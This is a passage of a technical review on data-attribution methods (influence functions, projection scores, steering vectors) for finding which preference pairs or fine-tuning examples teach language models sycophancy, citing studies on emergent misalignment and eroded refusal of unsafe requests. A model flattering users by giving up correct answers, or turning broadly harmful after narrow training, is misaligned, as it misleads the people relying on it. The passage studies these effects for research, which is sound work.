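An LDS of 1 means the scores put all the subsets in the right order. A test with 100 subsets takes 100 training runs, however large the dataset is. With 100 subsets, even scores with no predictive value would typically give a correlation of about 0.1 in either direction, so a small positive LDS is weak evidence that the scores are accurate.

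Researchers can also remove or flip the top-ranked pairs, retrain, and compare the result with a model trained after the same change to as many random pairs. This produces the largest effects. If the scores of 15,000 pairs follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the total score of a random half has a standard deviation of about $61s$. The top 300 pairs score $2.4s$ above the mean on average, so removing them should move the target about $730s$ further than removing 300 random pairs.

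### How noise hides a single pair

Suppose a model gives up its correct answer on 30% of 1,000 questions. The standard error of that rate is $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/1000}$, or about 1.4 percentage points. Testing two models on the same questions makes the comparison a little more precise, because only the questions where they differ contribute to the error. If they differ on 100 questions, the standard error of the difference between their rates is about 1 percentage point.

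Training adds randomness of its own. Two runs on identical data can produce different models if the random seed changes the order of the pairs or the initial LoRA weights. If the rate has a standard deviation of $s$ across runs, and removing a pair changes it by $\delta$ on average, then making $\delta$ as large as two standard errors takes

$$R = \frac{8s^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs with the pair and as many without it. The roughly 626 labels that Min and colleagues flipped lowered their reward model's accuracy by 7 points, an average of 0.011 points per label. If removing one pair changes the sycophancy rate by that much and $s$ is 1 point, $R$ is about 64,000. An effect of 1 point, which a group of pairs could plausibly have, takes only eight runs of each kind.

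A smooth target, such as the average margin between truthful and sycophantic answers, can show changes too small to flip any answer. Seed noise still affects it and also limits the LDS. If half of the variance between the retrained models comes from their seeds, even perfect influence scores would reach a correlation of only about 0.71. Averaging four seeds per subset raises this ceiling to about 0.89. A low LDS can therefore mean that the retraining was too noisy, so studies that report an LDS should also report how well two sets of retrained models agree.

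### Retraining small neural networks

Koh and colleagues found that, in logistic regression, influence estimates ranked the effects of removing groups of examples almost exactly as retraining did. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found much worse agreement in neural networks. Their most informative experiment used a network that classifies iris flowers and is small enough that they could invert its exact Hessian. For the test flower with the highest loss, they took the most influential sixth of the training flowers and correlated the estimated effect of removing each one with the effect measured by retraining.

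Basu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.97 between influence scores and retraining results for a network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but only 0.51 without it. In a separate test, widening the network from 8 to 50 units per layer lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. An approximate inverse can't explain these drops, although the network without weight decay did need a little damping. A new random start can't explain them either, because each retraining run began from the trained parameters. Reward models resemble the networks with lower correlations, since they have far more parameters than training pairs and often little or no weight decay.

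Basu and colleagues also found that accuracy varied a lot with the choice of test example. On ImageNet, a large image dataset, even the leave-one-out results were noisy, partly because of how the models had converged. This makes it hard to tell whether errors come from the estimate or the retraining. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) therefore re-examined the validation metrics and procedures, starting with models that meet the convexity assumption.

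Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement into five parts:

| Source of the gap | Retraining from scratch | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Starts from random parameters | Starts from the trained parameters |
| Proximity | Lets the parameters move freely | Penalises movement, through damping |
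| Non-convergence | May mostly reflect extra training | Treats the stopping point as a minimum |
| Linearisation | Follows the curved loss | Extrapolates along a straight line |
| Solver | Needs no inverse Hessian | Solves for the inverse approximately |

They measured each part of the gap on tasks including image classification and language modelling. Starting point, proximity and non-convergence accounted for most of it. For most of the networks, the errors from linearisation and the solver were at least ten times smaller.

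Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions answer a different question accurately. They called the answer the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). This is the small adjustment of the trained model that the damped Gauss-Newton formula approximates. With the Bradley-Terry loss, their definition becomes

$$\theta_i(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat p_j\,\|\,p_j(\theta)\big) + \epsilon\,\ell_i(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2$$

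Here $\hat p_j$ is the probability that the trained reward model gives to the label of pair $j$, and $p_j(\theta)$ is the probability under the new parameters. The first term penalises changed predictions, the second reweights pair $i$ (with $\epsilon = -1/n$ for removal), and the third is damping. When $\epsilon = 0$, the trained parameters minimise this objective exactly, so the original training need not have converged.

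Suppose a preference pair rewards a model for giving in when a user says "That's wrong!", but hundreds of other pairs reward the same behaviour. Retraining without that pair would probably change nothing. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) would also be close to zero, because unlearning the pair would disturb the model's predictions on all the others. The two measures can differ when a pair contains something no other pair covers. Retraining from a different random start might then produce a model that generalises differently, a possibility the PBRF excludes by keeping the parameters close to their trained values. The PBRF is therefore better suited to explaining a released model, while retraining is better suited to cleaning the data for the next one.

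High accuracy figures for influence functions therefore need scrutiny. Grosse and colleagues used the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) as their reference for language models, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) uses it for groups of examples. A method that matches the PBRF closely might still fail to predict how a retrained assistant would behave.

### Tests on language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on 20 examples of compliance with harmful requests, mixed with different numbers of harmless examples. They then asked which training examples were most influential when the model complied with a new harmful request. The table shows how often the top-ranked example for Llama-2 was one of the 20 harmful ones:

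| Harmless examples | Random guess | Gradient dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Similarity of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| 60 | 25% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| 230 | 8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |

For a response about insider trading, DataInf's top result was an example about recycling paper. Fine-tuning on harmless examples alone left the model almost as safe as before, so the harmful examples as a group must have caused the drop in safety. That comparison is better evidence than most detection tests provide. Individual scores are harder to judge, because removing one of 20 similar examples may have almost no effect.

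Li and colleagues also retrained the models on only the most influential examples for two classification-like tasks and for mathematics problems. For sorting emotions and transforming sentences, examples selected using influence functions gave worse models than those selected by similarity of activations. For mathematics, all the methods did about as well as training on the full dataset.

Li and colleagues offer three explanations. One of them, unstable convergence, fits the earlier results on small networks. Another is that the Hessian of a LoRA model has low rank, so the damped inverse $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$ and the method reduces to a gradient dot product. The inverse is close to $I/\lambda$ in most directions, but it can differ a great deal in the few directions where the Gauss-Newton curvature isn't zero, and the gradients of the training pairs lie in those directions.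 Strong damping can still make the correction negligible, as in the earlier worked example.

They also argue that parameter changes don't track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless or harmful data moved Llama-2's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, yet only the harmful data made it unsafe. This objection is weak because an influence score is the dot product of the parameter change and the target gradient, so it depends on the direction of the change as well as its size.

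*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, by Rosser and Lee, includes a removal test with a matched random group. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations. The bad advice caused emergent misalignment, in which narrow harmful training makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions as well. They then removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest and retrained:

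| Examples removed | Share of bad examples found | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Highest EK-FAC scores | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Highest activation-based scores | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Highest language-model ratings | 97.3% | 0.0% |

Removing the examples flagged by EK-FAC reduced misalignment by about a third, but removing random examples produced most of the same drop. With 800 answers per model, the remaining difference of 1.8 points is about one standard error, before allowing for seed noise. The activation-based method found slightly fewer of the bad examples than EK-FAC but reduced misalignment far more, so measuring the share of bad data found is a poor substitute for retraining. In ordinary OLMo 3 fine-tuning data, the same family of methods mostly failed to beat random removal.

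Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Under the Influence*. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, with controlled splits of the data, to check whether supposedly influential examples matter for linguistic phenomena and factual knowledge. They compared three methods, K-FAC, GradSim and TrackStar. On average the influential examples were relevant, but some didn't have the property under study, and the share and kind of relevant examples varied between settings. Similarly, a preference pair could promote sycophancy without containing any, like the quality mistakes in the worked example.

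Differentiating through the training run, as MAGIC does, also avoids the proximity and non-convergence gaps that Bae and colleagues identified. The predictions can still fail when the model is retrained with a different seed.

### Deleting examples and rewriting them

Even if removing influential examples has little effect, changing what they teach might have a large one. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with supervised fine-tuning in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. Their main target was abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. They used EK-FAC to score 64,000 training examples by their influence on the probability of 300 abstaining answers. They then selected the 1,600 examples predicted to promote abstention most (the "helpful" end of the ranking) and the 1,600 predicted to discourage it most (the "harmful" end).

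The researchers deleted the examples selected by influence score, doubled their weight, or kept the prompts and replaced the responses. Some of the new responses were refusals, and others were agreements to comply. Each time, the researchers retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order, then compared the result with models retrained after the same change to random groups of examples.

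In all four models they tested, deletion and upweighting had small, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Changing the weight further or choosing 800 or 3,200 examples instead didn't produce a consistent pattern. Training used no weight decay, the condition under which Basu and colleagues had found poor agreement. Rewriting worked much better. This table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after the selected responses had been replaced with refusals to answer:

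| Model | No rewriting | Random examples | "Helpful" end | "Harmful" end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The models also abstained on some questions they should have answered. For OLMo2-7B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77% to 68% after rewriting the "harmful" end, and to 73% after rewriting random examples.

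The pattern was less clear for refusing unsafe requests, which Luo and colleagues tested only on OLMo2-7B. Replacing the "helpful" responses with compliant ones lowered the model's score on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, from 84.1% to 41.6%, but replacing random responses also lowered the score, to 63.1%. On the harmful requests in another benchmark, WildJailbreak, the model scored almost the same after either replacement (33.4% for "helpful" examples and 34.6% for random ones). Deleting examples hardly changed either benchmark score. Much of the effect on safety therefore came from adding 1,600 compliant responses, and the choice of prompts mattered only on some tests.

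These results suggest that the ranking finds prompts where new responses have unusually large effects on the target behaviour. Rewriting responses from either end of the ranking usually worked, so an example's relevance may matter more for rewriting than whether its original response helped or harmed. The results don't show that the influence scores were accurate for the original data. The scores predict the effects of reweighting, and those predictions mostly failed.

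A simpler way to find relevant prompts is to look at activations. Luo and colleagues trained a linear probe to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, then selected the examples whose activations projected most strongly onto its direction. When they replaced the responses with compliant ones, these examples had effects comparable to the influence-selected ones, and larger effects early in training. When they replaced the responses with refusals to answer, the projection-selected examples did much worse, probably because many of the original responses already abstained and so changed little. In a wider comparison on OLMo2-1B, examples selected by EK-FAC influence scores had larger and more lasting effects than those selected by TRAK, gradient dot products or example loss.

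Scores from a small model may also be useful for a larger one. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B shared 41.5% of their "helpful" examples and 49.5% of their "harmful" ones. Rewriting examples selected with OLMo2-1B still generally affected the other three models more than rewriting random examples did, though by varying amounts.

### What this means for relabelling pairs

Relabelling a preference pair lies between deleting and rewriting it. Like rewriting, it changes what the model learns from the pair. If the trained model gives the original label a probability of 0.95, the predicted effect of relabelling is 20 times that of deletion. By the formula above, a retraining test then needs 1/400 as many runs to detect the effect of relabelling.

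However, relabelling can only choose between the responses already in the pair. If a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5 and both responses agree, no label rewards a correction. The closer equivalent of what Luo and colleagues did would be to write a new chosen response that politely gives 6, and keep one of the agreeing responses as the rejected one. Their study involved neither preference pairs nor sycophancy, so this might not work as well as it did for abstention. A correction also has to address the user's particular claim, whereas a simple abstention suits almost any prompt. Correcting a user who is right would replace sycophancy with unwarranted contradiction.

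Researchers should draw the random comparison group from pairs in which the chosen response is more flattering by the same amount as in the top-ranked group. If they draw it from the whole dataset, flipping 500 top-ranked pairs that favour flattery may reduce sycophancy more than flipping 500 random pairs just because it flips more labels that favour flattery. The groups must be matched for the difference to measure what the influence scores add to a rating of the text. Deleting each group in a separate run would show how much the original labels had contributed.

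### When a query retrieves its own format

Gradient-based scores may also pick out examples that look like the target instead of examples that teach the behaviour. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated the two by rewriting questions from five benchmarks into seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, and JSON (a structured data format). They computed gradients for 64 examples in each of the 35 combinations and measured the average cosine similarity $\hat c(A,B)$ between the gradients in sets $A$ and $B$. Individual gradients are noisy, so they divided by the similarity within each set:

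$$\tilde c(A,B) = \frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{\hat c(A,A)\,\hat c(B,B)}}$$

The corrected similarity was about 0.4 between different benchmarks in the same type of format and close to 0 between versions of the same benchmark in different types of format. So a science question with a lettered answer was more similar to an arithmetic question with a lettered answer than to the same science question in JSON. This held across four model families and from early pretraining checkpoints through post-training.

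Kim and colleagues then examined the training data that LESS had selected for three benchmarks from a pool of 270,000 examples. Each benchmark's own answer format was more common in the selected data than in the pool: lettered answers were 3.7 times as common for a multiple-choice benchmark, step-by-step reasoning was 2.4 times as common for a benchmark that uses it, and short answers were 1.9 times as common for a short-answer benchmark. Selecting for format may be worthwhile if the aim is a higher benchmark score, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, but it is a problem if the aim is to explain a behaviour.

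Their experiments used gradients of single responses, without a curvature correction. In a preference pair's gradient, any format the two responses share should largely cancel, but their differences remain. Sycophantic responses often differ from truthful ones in form. They may open with "You're right" or an apology, use more exclamation marks, or run longer.

Suppose the gradient of a sycophancy query has a component of 3 for apologetic wording and 1 for giving up a correct answer. In one preference pair, the preferred response apologizes to a user who is right, and the pair's gradient has components of 2 and 0. In another, the preferred response bluntly gives in to a user who is wrong, and the components are 0 and 2. Ignoring curvature, each pair's influence score is the dot product of its gradient with the query's. The scores are 6 and 2, so the first pair, which is harmless, ranks higher.

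To detect influence that comes from wording, researchers can write a second set of comparisons with the same wording but in which the user is right, so agreement is correct. If this matched query has a gradient of 3 for wording and 0 for capitulation, the apology pair scores 6 and the capitulation pair scores 0. Influence scores are linear in the target gradient, so subtracting the second set of scores from the first gives 0 for the apology pair and 2 for the capitulation pair. This subtraction also removes any general habit of agreement that the two queries share, which may be one of the real sources of sycophancy. A pair whose score falls to zero may therefore still contribute to sycophancy, and only retraining can settle its effect.

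Researchers can also reword the query without changing its meaning. The sycophantic answer could be a bare "5", and the truthful one could apologize for the confusion before giving 6. If the top-ranked pairs change completely, the original ranking depended on wording. Another baseline ranks pairs only by the words they share with the query. If removing its top pairs changes the retrained model as much as removing the top pairs by influence score, the gradients add nothing.

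The evaluation after retraining should include questions in a format that the influence query didn't use, because removing pairs that begin with "You're right" might only teach the model to give in using different words. The comparison group should contain pairs with the same opening phrases, lengths and formats but low influence scores. If flipping the preference labels in that group reduces sycophancy just as much, the ranking reflected those surface features.

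## Steering directions as attribution scores

Projection scores measure how far a training example's activations lie along a steering direction. They are much faster to compute than influence scores because they need no gradients. They roughly approximate influence scores, and the steps of the approximation show when the two will diverge.

### Extracting a direction from contrasting responses

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, extracted a sycophancy direction from multiple-choice questions about politics and language research, taken from the Perez benchmark. They ran each question through the model twice, once ending with the letter of the sycophantic answer and once with the letter of the other answer. The direction is the average difference in activations at that letter:

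$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y_+,\,y_-)\in\mathcal{D}}\big[a(x,y_+) - a(x,y_-)\big]$$

Here $a(x,y)$ is the activation at a chosen layer for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. The sycophantic answer is $y_+$, and the other answer is $y_-$. The computation takes less than five minutes on one GPU.

In one example, a user suggests eating only dessert for all meals. Llama 2 7B Chat called this a great idea when the vector was added at layer 13, and declined to recommend the diet when it was subtracted. The average effect on sycophancy was modest. GPT-4 rated the sycophancy of answers to 50 open-ended questions out of 10, and the average rose from 0.58 to 1.26 when the vector was added and fell to 0.26 when it was subtracted. On multiple-choice questions, adding the vector to the 13-billion-parameter model slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60.

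Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, use full responses instead of single letters. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) describes how to compute them. Researchers instruct the model to display a trait in one set of responses and avoid it in another, average the activations over all the words of each response, and subtract one set's mean from the other's. A second language model usually checks that each response is coherent and follows the instruction to display or avoid the trait.

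The choice of contrast determines what the direction measures. In the multiple-choice format, the activations for "A" and "B" always differ, so the sycophantic answer must be "A" about as often as "B" for this difference to cancel out. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) avoids the problem by using 200 pairs in which both members end in the same answer token.

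Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found that a direction for agreement on contested opinions was nearly perpendicular to one for factual error, with a cosine similarity below 0.14 in every model tested. A direction extracted from political questions may therefore be poor at identifying which preference pairs teach a model to give up correct answers.

### From an influence score to a projection

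Kowal and colleagues developed Concept Influence to trace a general trait instead of one particular answer. Kowal and colleagues keep the influence formula but change the target quantity to the activation along a direction $v$:

$$m_v(\theta) = v\cdot a(x_{\text{test}};\theta)$$

For the test text $x_{\text{test}}$ they use replies from the fine-tuned model that a judge rated highest for the trait. Let $J_{\text{test}}$ be the matrix of derivatives of these activations with respect to the parameters. The target gradient is then $J_{\text{test}}^\top v$, and the score of training example $i$ becomes

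$$\mathcal{I}_v(i) = -\,v^\top J_{\text{test}}\,H^{-1} g_i$$

(Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign. With it, a positive score again means that extra weight on the example raises the target.)

This change discards information about the layers above the chosen one. Their parameters can't affect the activations at that layer, so their part of the target gradient is zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, Kowal and colleagues used a direction at layer 16, halfway through the model. With a curvature approximation that treats layers separately, such as EK-FAC, an example's score therefore excludes its effect on parameters in the upper half. If training changed those parameters so that an existing representation of "the user is wrong" led to agreement, Concept Influence would miss it.

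The next step sets the Hessian to the identity matrix. As with gradient dot products, this discards the information about how strongly the rest of the data resist each change. By the chain rule, the relevant part of the example's gradient is $J_i^\top\delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the gradient of its loss with respect to the activations, so the score becomes

$$\mathcal{I}_v(i) \approx -\,v^\top M_i\,\delta_i, \qquad M_i = J_{\text{test}}J_i^\top$$

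The matrix $M_i$, which Kowal and colleagues call the cross-input kernel, describes how a parameter update from the training example changes the activations on the test text. In a single linear layer $a = Wh$ with input $h$, a gradient step on the training example changes $W$ by a multiple of $\delta_i h_i^\top$, which changes the test activation by the same multiple of $\delta_i\,(h_i\cdot h_{\text{test}})$. In this case $M_i$ is the identity matrix multiplied by $h_i\cdot h_{\text{test}}$, the similarity of the two inputs.

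Kowal and colleagues then set $M_i$ to the identity, which leaves

$$\mathcal{I}_v(i) \approx -\,v\cdot\delta_i$$

This treats every training example as equally relevant to the test text. In the linear layer, an example whose input is perpendicular to the test input has no effect on the test activation, yet it can now get a high score.

Real models seem to depend on this similarity. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that when training and evaluation prompts had similar representations before fine-tuning, fine-tuning shifted their activations in similar directions. The shifts were much less similar for prompts from two unrelated datasets.

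The last step removes the remaining gradient. Kowal and colleagues reason that the loss pushes the activations from those of the model's own response $y'$ toward those of the training response $y$, so they replace $-\delta_i$ with the difference between the two:

$$s_{\text{PD}}(i) = v\cdot\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big]$$

This is the projection difference, which Chen and colleagues had proposed for screening fine-tuning data. The substitution has a solid basis only at the model's output, where the negative gradient of the language-modelling loss equals the training token minus the model's average prediction. At a middle layer it is an analogy, because two responses can differ there in ways that the upper layers ignore, and these differences affect the projection but not the gradient.

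The simplest version, the vector filter, also drops the model's own response and scores each example by $v\cdot a(x,y)$. It doesn't require generating any text, but it gives high scores to sycophantic responses that the model would have written anyway, and training on these changes the model little. Yang and colleagues used scores of this type, after subtracting an average, to compare training stages.

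### Scoring a preference pair

In a preference pair, the rejected response can take the place of the model's own. Replacing both log-probability gradients in the DPO gradient with activation differences, as above, makes the model's own response appear in both terms, so it cancels:

$$s_{\text{pair}}(i) = \beta\,(1-p_i)\;v\cdot\big[a(x,y_c) - a(x,y_r)\big]$$

Before the first DPO update, $\beta(1-p_i)$ is the same for every pair, so ranking by the dot product alone gives the same order as ranking with this factor included. Later in training, dropping the factor discards information about what the policy has learned from the other pairs. The calculation takes two forward passes per pair and requires no text generation.

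The worked example with 80 pairs shows what the ranking captures if its two features, quality and agreement, stand in for activations. One possible direction contrasts answers that differ only in agreement. Another contrasts a sycophantic answer, which is wrong and agrees, with a truthful one, which is correct and disagrees.

| Pairs | Number | Influence score | Projection, agreement only | Projection, sycophantic minus truthful |
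|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator chose the agreeing response | 30 | +0.0167 | +1 | +1 |
| Annotator chose the disagreeing response | 10 | −0.0500 | −1 | −1 |
| Annotator chose the better response | 30 | −0.0167 | 0 | −1 |
| Annotator chose the worse response | 10 | +0.0500 | 0 | +1 |

The agreement-only direction assigns a score of zero to the ten quality mistakes, even though they have the highest influence scores. The direction computed from sycophantic and truthful answers gives all 80 pairs the correct sign, but it scores the mistakes the same as the 30 pairs that favour agreement, because the projection doesn't account for how surprising each label is.

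The predicted effect of relabelling a pair does not depend on surprise either, and here it is exactly proportional to the projection on this second direction. Relabelling any of the top 40 pairs changes the target by −0.067. A projection score may therefore be a better guide to which labels to swap than to which pairs to delete.

The match depends on both features having the same curvature. In the modified example with 400 quality pairs, relabelling an agreement-favouring pair should have ten times the effect of relabelling a quality mistake, but the projection gives both the same score.

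### How well projections find influential examples

Kowal and colleagues tested these scores on supervised fine-tuning data, not preference pairs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on four datasets: biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and maths problems with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples with each method, removed the highest- or lowest-scoring ones, retrained, and had a language model rate the new model's answers for evil or sycophancy from 0 to 100.

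For sycophancy in Qwen, both Concept Influence and the projection difference outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest this is because the original model was already slightly sycophantic, at about 5%, so subtracting its own response isolated the examples that would increase the trait. In Llama, the vector-based methods also outperformed influence functions, and even the simple vector filter worked well on opinions and medical advice.

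These comparisons involve retraining, but they may slightly favour the vector methods, because the usual recipe for persona vectors relies on a judge's trait ratings and the outcome was also determined by a judge's ratings. The datasets were also half harmful by design. Preference data contain subtler differences, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that pairs favouring unwarranted agreement were nearly matched by pairs opposing it.

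The projections became unreliable when the training data and the test questions came from different domains. When the training data was the maths mistakes and the trait was evil, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to identify the harmful examples, and the projection difference was less reliable than influence functions. In one harmful example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the response doubles 48 instead of halving it. Nothing in this text is evil, so if training on it makes a model behave badly elsewhere, the effect must come from how parameter updates carry over between inputs. Setting $M_i$ to the identity discards this information. The projections would have the same problem with a preference pair that makes a model sycophantic without containing any sycophancy.

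The methods also ranked the examples differently. Scores from influence functions and Concept Influence correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets. Both methods use gradients and the same curvature approximation, so most of the disagreement must come from the choice of target. The three vector-based methods generally agreed more with each other than the gradient-free ones among them agreed with influence functions. Kowal and colleagues conclude that the two families measure different notions of influence.

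The difference in speed is large. The table gives the time to score 1,000 examples:

| Method | Time (seconds) | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 | 20.4 times |
| Projection difference | 142 | 8.2 times |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | About the same |
| Influence functions | 1,161 | 1 |

The times for the last two exclude the curvature calculation, so the projections' speed advantage is larger than these times suggest. Most of the projection difference's time is spent generating the model's own responses, which isn't necessary for preference pairs. If scoring a pair takes twice as long as scoring one response, the 260,000 pairs for OLMo-3-7B would take about 8 hours with the vector filter and a week with influence functions.

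Kowal and colleagues also tested the methods on OpenAssistant, a dataset of real conversations of which 2 to 3% are toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on the full dataset raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same benchmark score and an evil score of 0.8. Toxic text is easy to recognise from its content, so this task suits a method that uses only the text. They did not test sycophancy on this dataset.

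### What it would mean for the two methods to agree

Influence scores and a steering direction could agree by ranking the preference pairs in the same order. This is the easiest kind of agreement to test, but the result is hard to interpret. Both rankings could place pairs whose chosen response opens with "You're right" near the top, and so match because of that phrase rather than sycophancy. If the rankings differ, the comparison can't show which one is wrong.

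They could also agree in their effect on retraining, meaning that changing the top pairs from either ranking reduces sycophancy by the same amount, even if the pairs differ. In the worked example, the reward model initially gives a sycophantic answer a 50% probability of being preferred over a truthful one. Removing five quality mistakes lowers that probability to 33%, and so does removing a separate set of 15 pairs that favour agreement. In an experiment by Luo and colleagues, rewriting examples selected by influence and rewriting examples selected by projection had comparable effects in one condition.

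A stricter test is whether the direction itself shrinks when the top-ranked pairs are removed. In the worked example, removing the 15 agreement-favouring pairs lowers the weight on agreement from 1.10 to 0.41. Removing the five quality mistakes leaves that weight at 1.10 but raises the weight on quality. Both removals improve the behaviour equally, but only the first would show up in the representation of agreement.

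There are several ways to measure whether a direction "shrinks" when a language model is retrained. Researchers could extract the direction again from the retrained model and check whether the gap between sycophantic and truthful responses has narrowed. They could keep the old direction and measure whether the model's ordinary replies lie less far along it than before. Or they could test whether steering still works. A model can change on one of these measures without changing on the others.

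Extracting the direction again may show little change, because it seems to exist before preference training begins. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted persona vectors for four traits, including sycophancy, from 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. The vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and early ones could steer the finished assistant. Panickssery and colleagues also found that vectors from the base version of Llama 2 steered the chat version.

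Preference training affected how well steering worked. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the sycophancy vector had less effect on OLMo 3 after the DPO stage, whereas Yang and colleagues found that the model's scores on all three sycophancy benchmarks rose at that stage. These findings are compatible because the studies use different prompts and judges. The steering effect is also measured as the increase over the model's unsteered behaviour, so it can fall without the model becoming less sycophantic.

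### A DPO experiment with a sham control

Pandey tested whether preference training can reduce sycophancy while leaving the related representation intact. He built 1,000 preference pairs from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. In each prompt, a user proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct. The chosen response corrected the user if they were wrong and agreed if they were right. Using both kinds of prompt prevented the models from simply learning to disagree.

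Pandey trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-IT on these pairs with DPO and LoRA. As a control, he gave each model sham training on the same prompts with the chosen and rejected responses swapped at random. This kept the amount of training the same and removed any consistent preference.

To measure the representation, he trained a probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to distinguish prompts with a wrong user from prompts with a right one. He then tested whether the same probe could separate false statements from true ones. The table reports its AUC on that second task:

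| Model | Sycophancy before | Sycophancy after anti-sycophancy DPO | Probe AUC before | Probe AUC after anti-sycophancy DPO | Probe AUC after sham DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 28% | 2% | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 52% | 28% | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

Sycophancy fell by 93% in Mistral and 46% in Gemma. The probe's AUC changed by at most 0.026, within the 0.05 margin Pandey had set in advance.

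The probe's labels record whether the user is wrong, not whether the model agrees, so the probe measures something like error detection. A model that has learned to correct wrong users and confirm right ones needs this information, so it would be odd if the training had erased it. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a steering direction for agreement would also survive the training. AUC also depends only on the order of the projections, so it wouldn't change if the gap between the two groups shrank uniformly.

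Still, the experiment shows that a thousand preference pairs can change behaviour a great deal without much change in a closely related representation. Pandey found the same pattern in released models. Zephyr-7B, made from Mistral-7B with DPO, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as Mistral-7B, but the attention heads (the components that move information between words) that mattered for sycophancy overlapped just as much with those for factual falsehoods. Between Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, while the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Developers change many things between releases, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the one with a sham control.

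If preference pairs mainly change how a model uses a representation it already has, a test for whether the representation shrinks could fail even when the influence scores are correct. Researchers would instead have to measure how strongly the model's replies depend on the direction. For Llama, this dependence grew as sycophancy fell. Removing Pandey's direction from the activations raised sycophancy by 10.5 percentage points in the older model and by 27 points in the newer one.

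### Using influence to choose the steering data

Influence scores can also help construct a steering direction. An ordinary steering direction weights every contrasting example equally, even those that barely express the concept. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, gave more weight to examples with high influence scores.

The method starts with short prompts that each have two completions, one with the concept and one without, such as "striding giraffe" and "soaring cloud". It measures the difference in average log-probability per token between the two. For each layer, it uses EK-FAC to estimate how much each candidate example would raise this difference. A softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The method then uses the weights to fit a map that moves activations from text without the concept toward text with it, or the reverse to suppress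 the concept.

The candidates could include sentences that weren't in the model's training data. For such a sentence, the influence score estimates the effect of training on it. Dixon and colleagues also estimated the curvature from only 100 extracts of Wikipedia articles, as a stand-in for the real training data.

The method worked best for suppressing toxic text. For Gemma-2-2B, a judge rated 34.4% of continuations as toxic without steering, 9.5% with LinEAS, an existing steering method, and 1.8% with LinEAS on data weighted by influence scores. Accuracy on MMLU was 52% with or without the weights. For Llama-3.2-3B, weighting lowered the share of toxic continuations from 10.1% to 5.2%.

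Results for other concepts were mixed. In one test of steering Llama to write about everyday objects, the unweighted method AcT succeeded in 25% of cases, while the weighted version succeeded in only 3% and made the text far less fluent. With Gemma, the weighted version of AcT succeeded in 72% of cases and the unweighted version in 71%, but with weighting, accuracy on MMLU fell from 47% to 27%. Dixon and colleagues did not test sycophancy.

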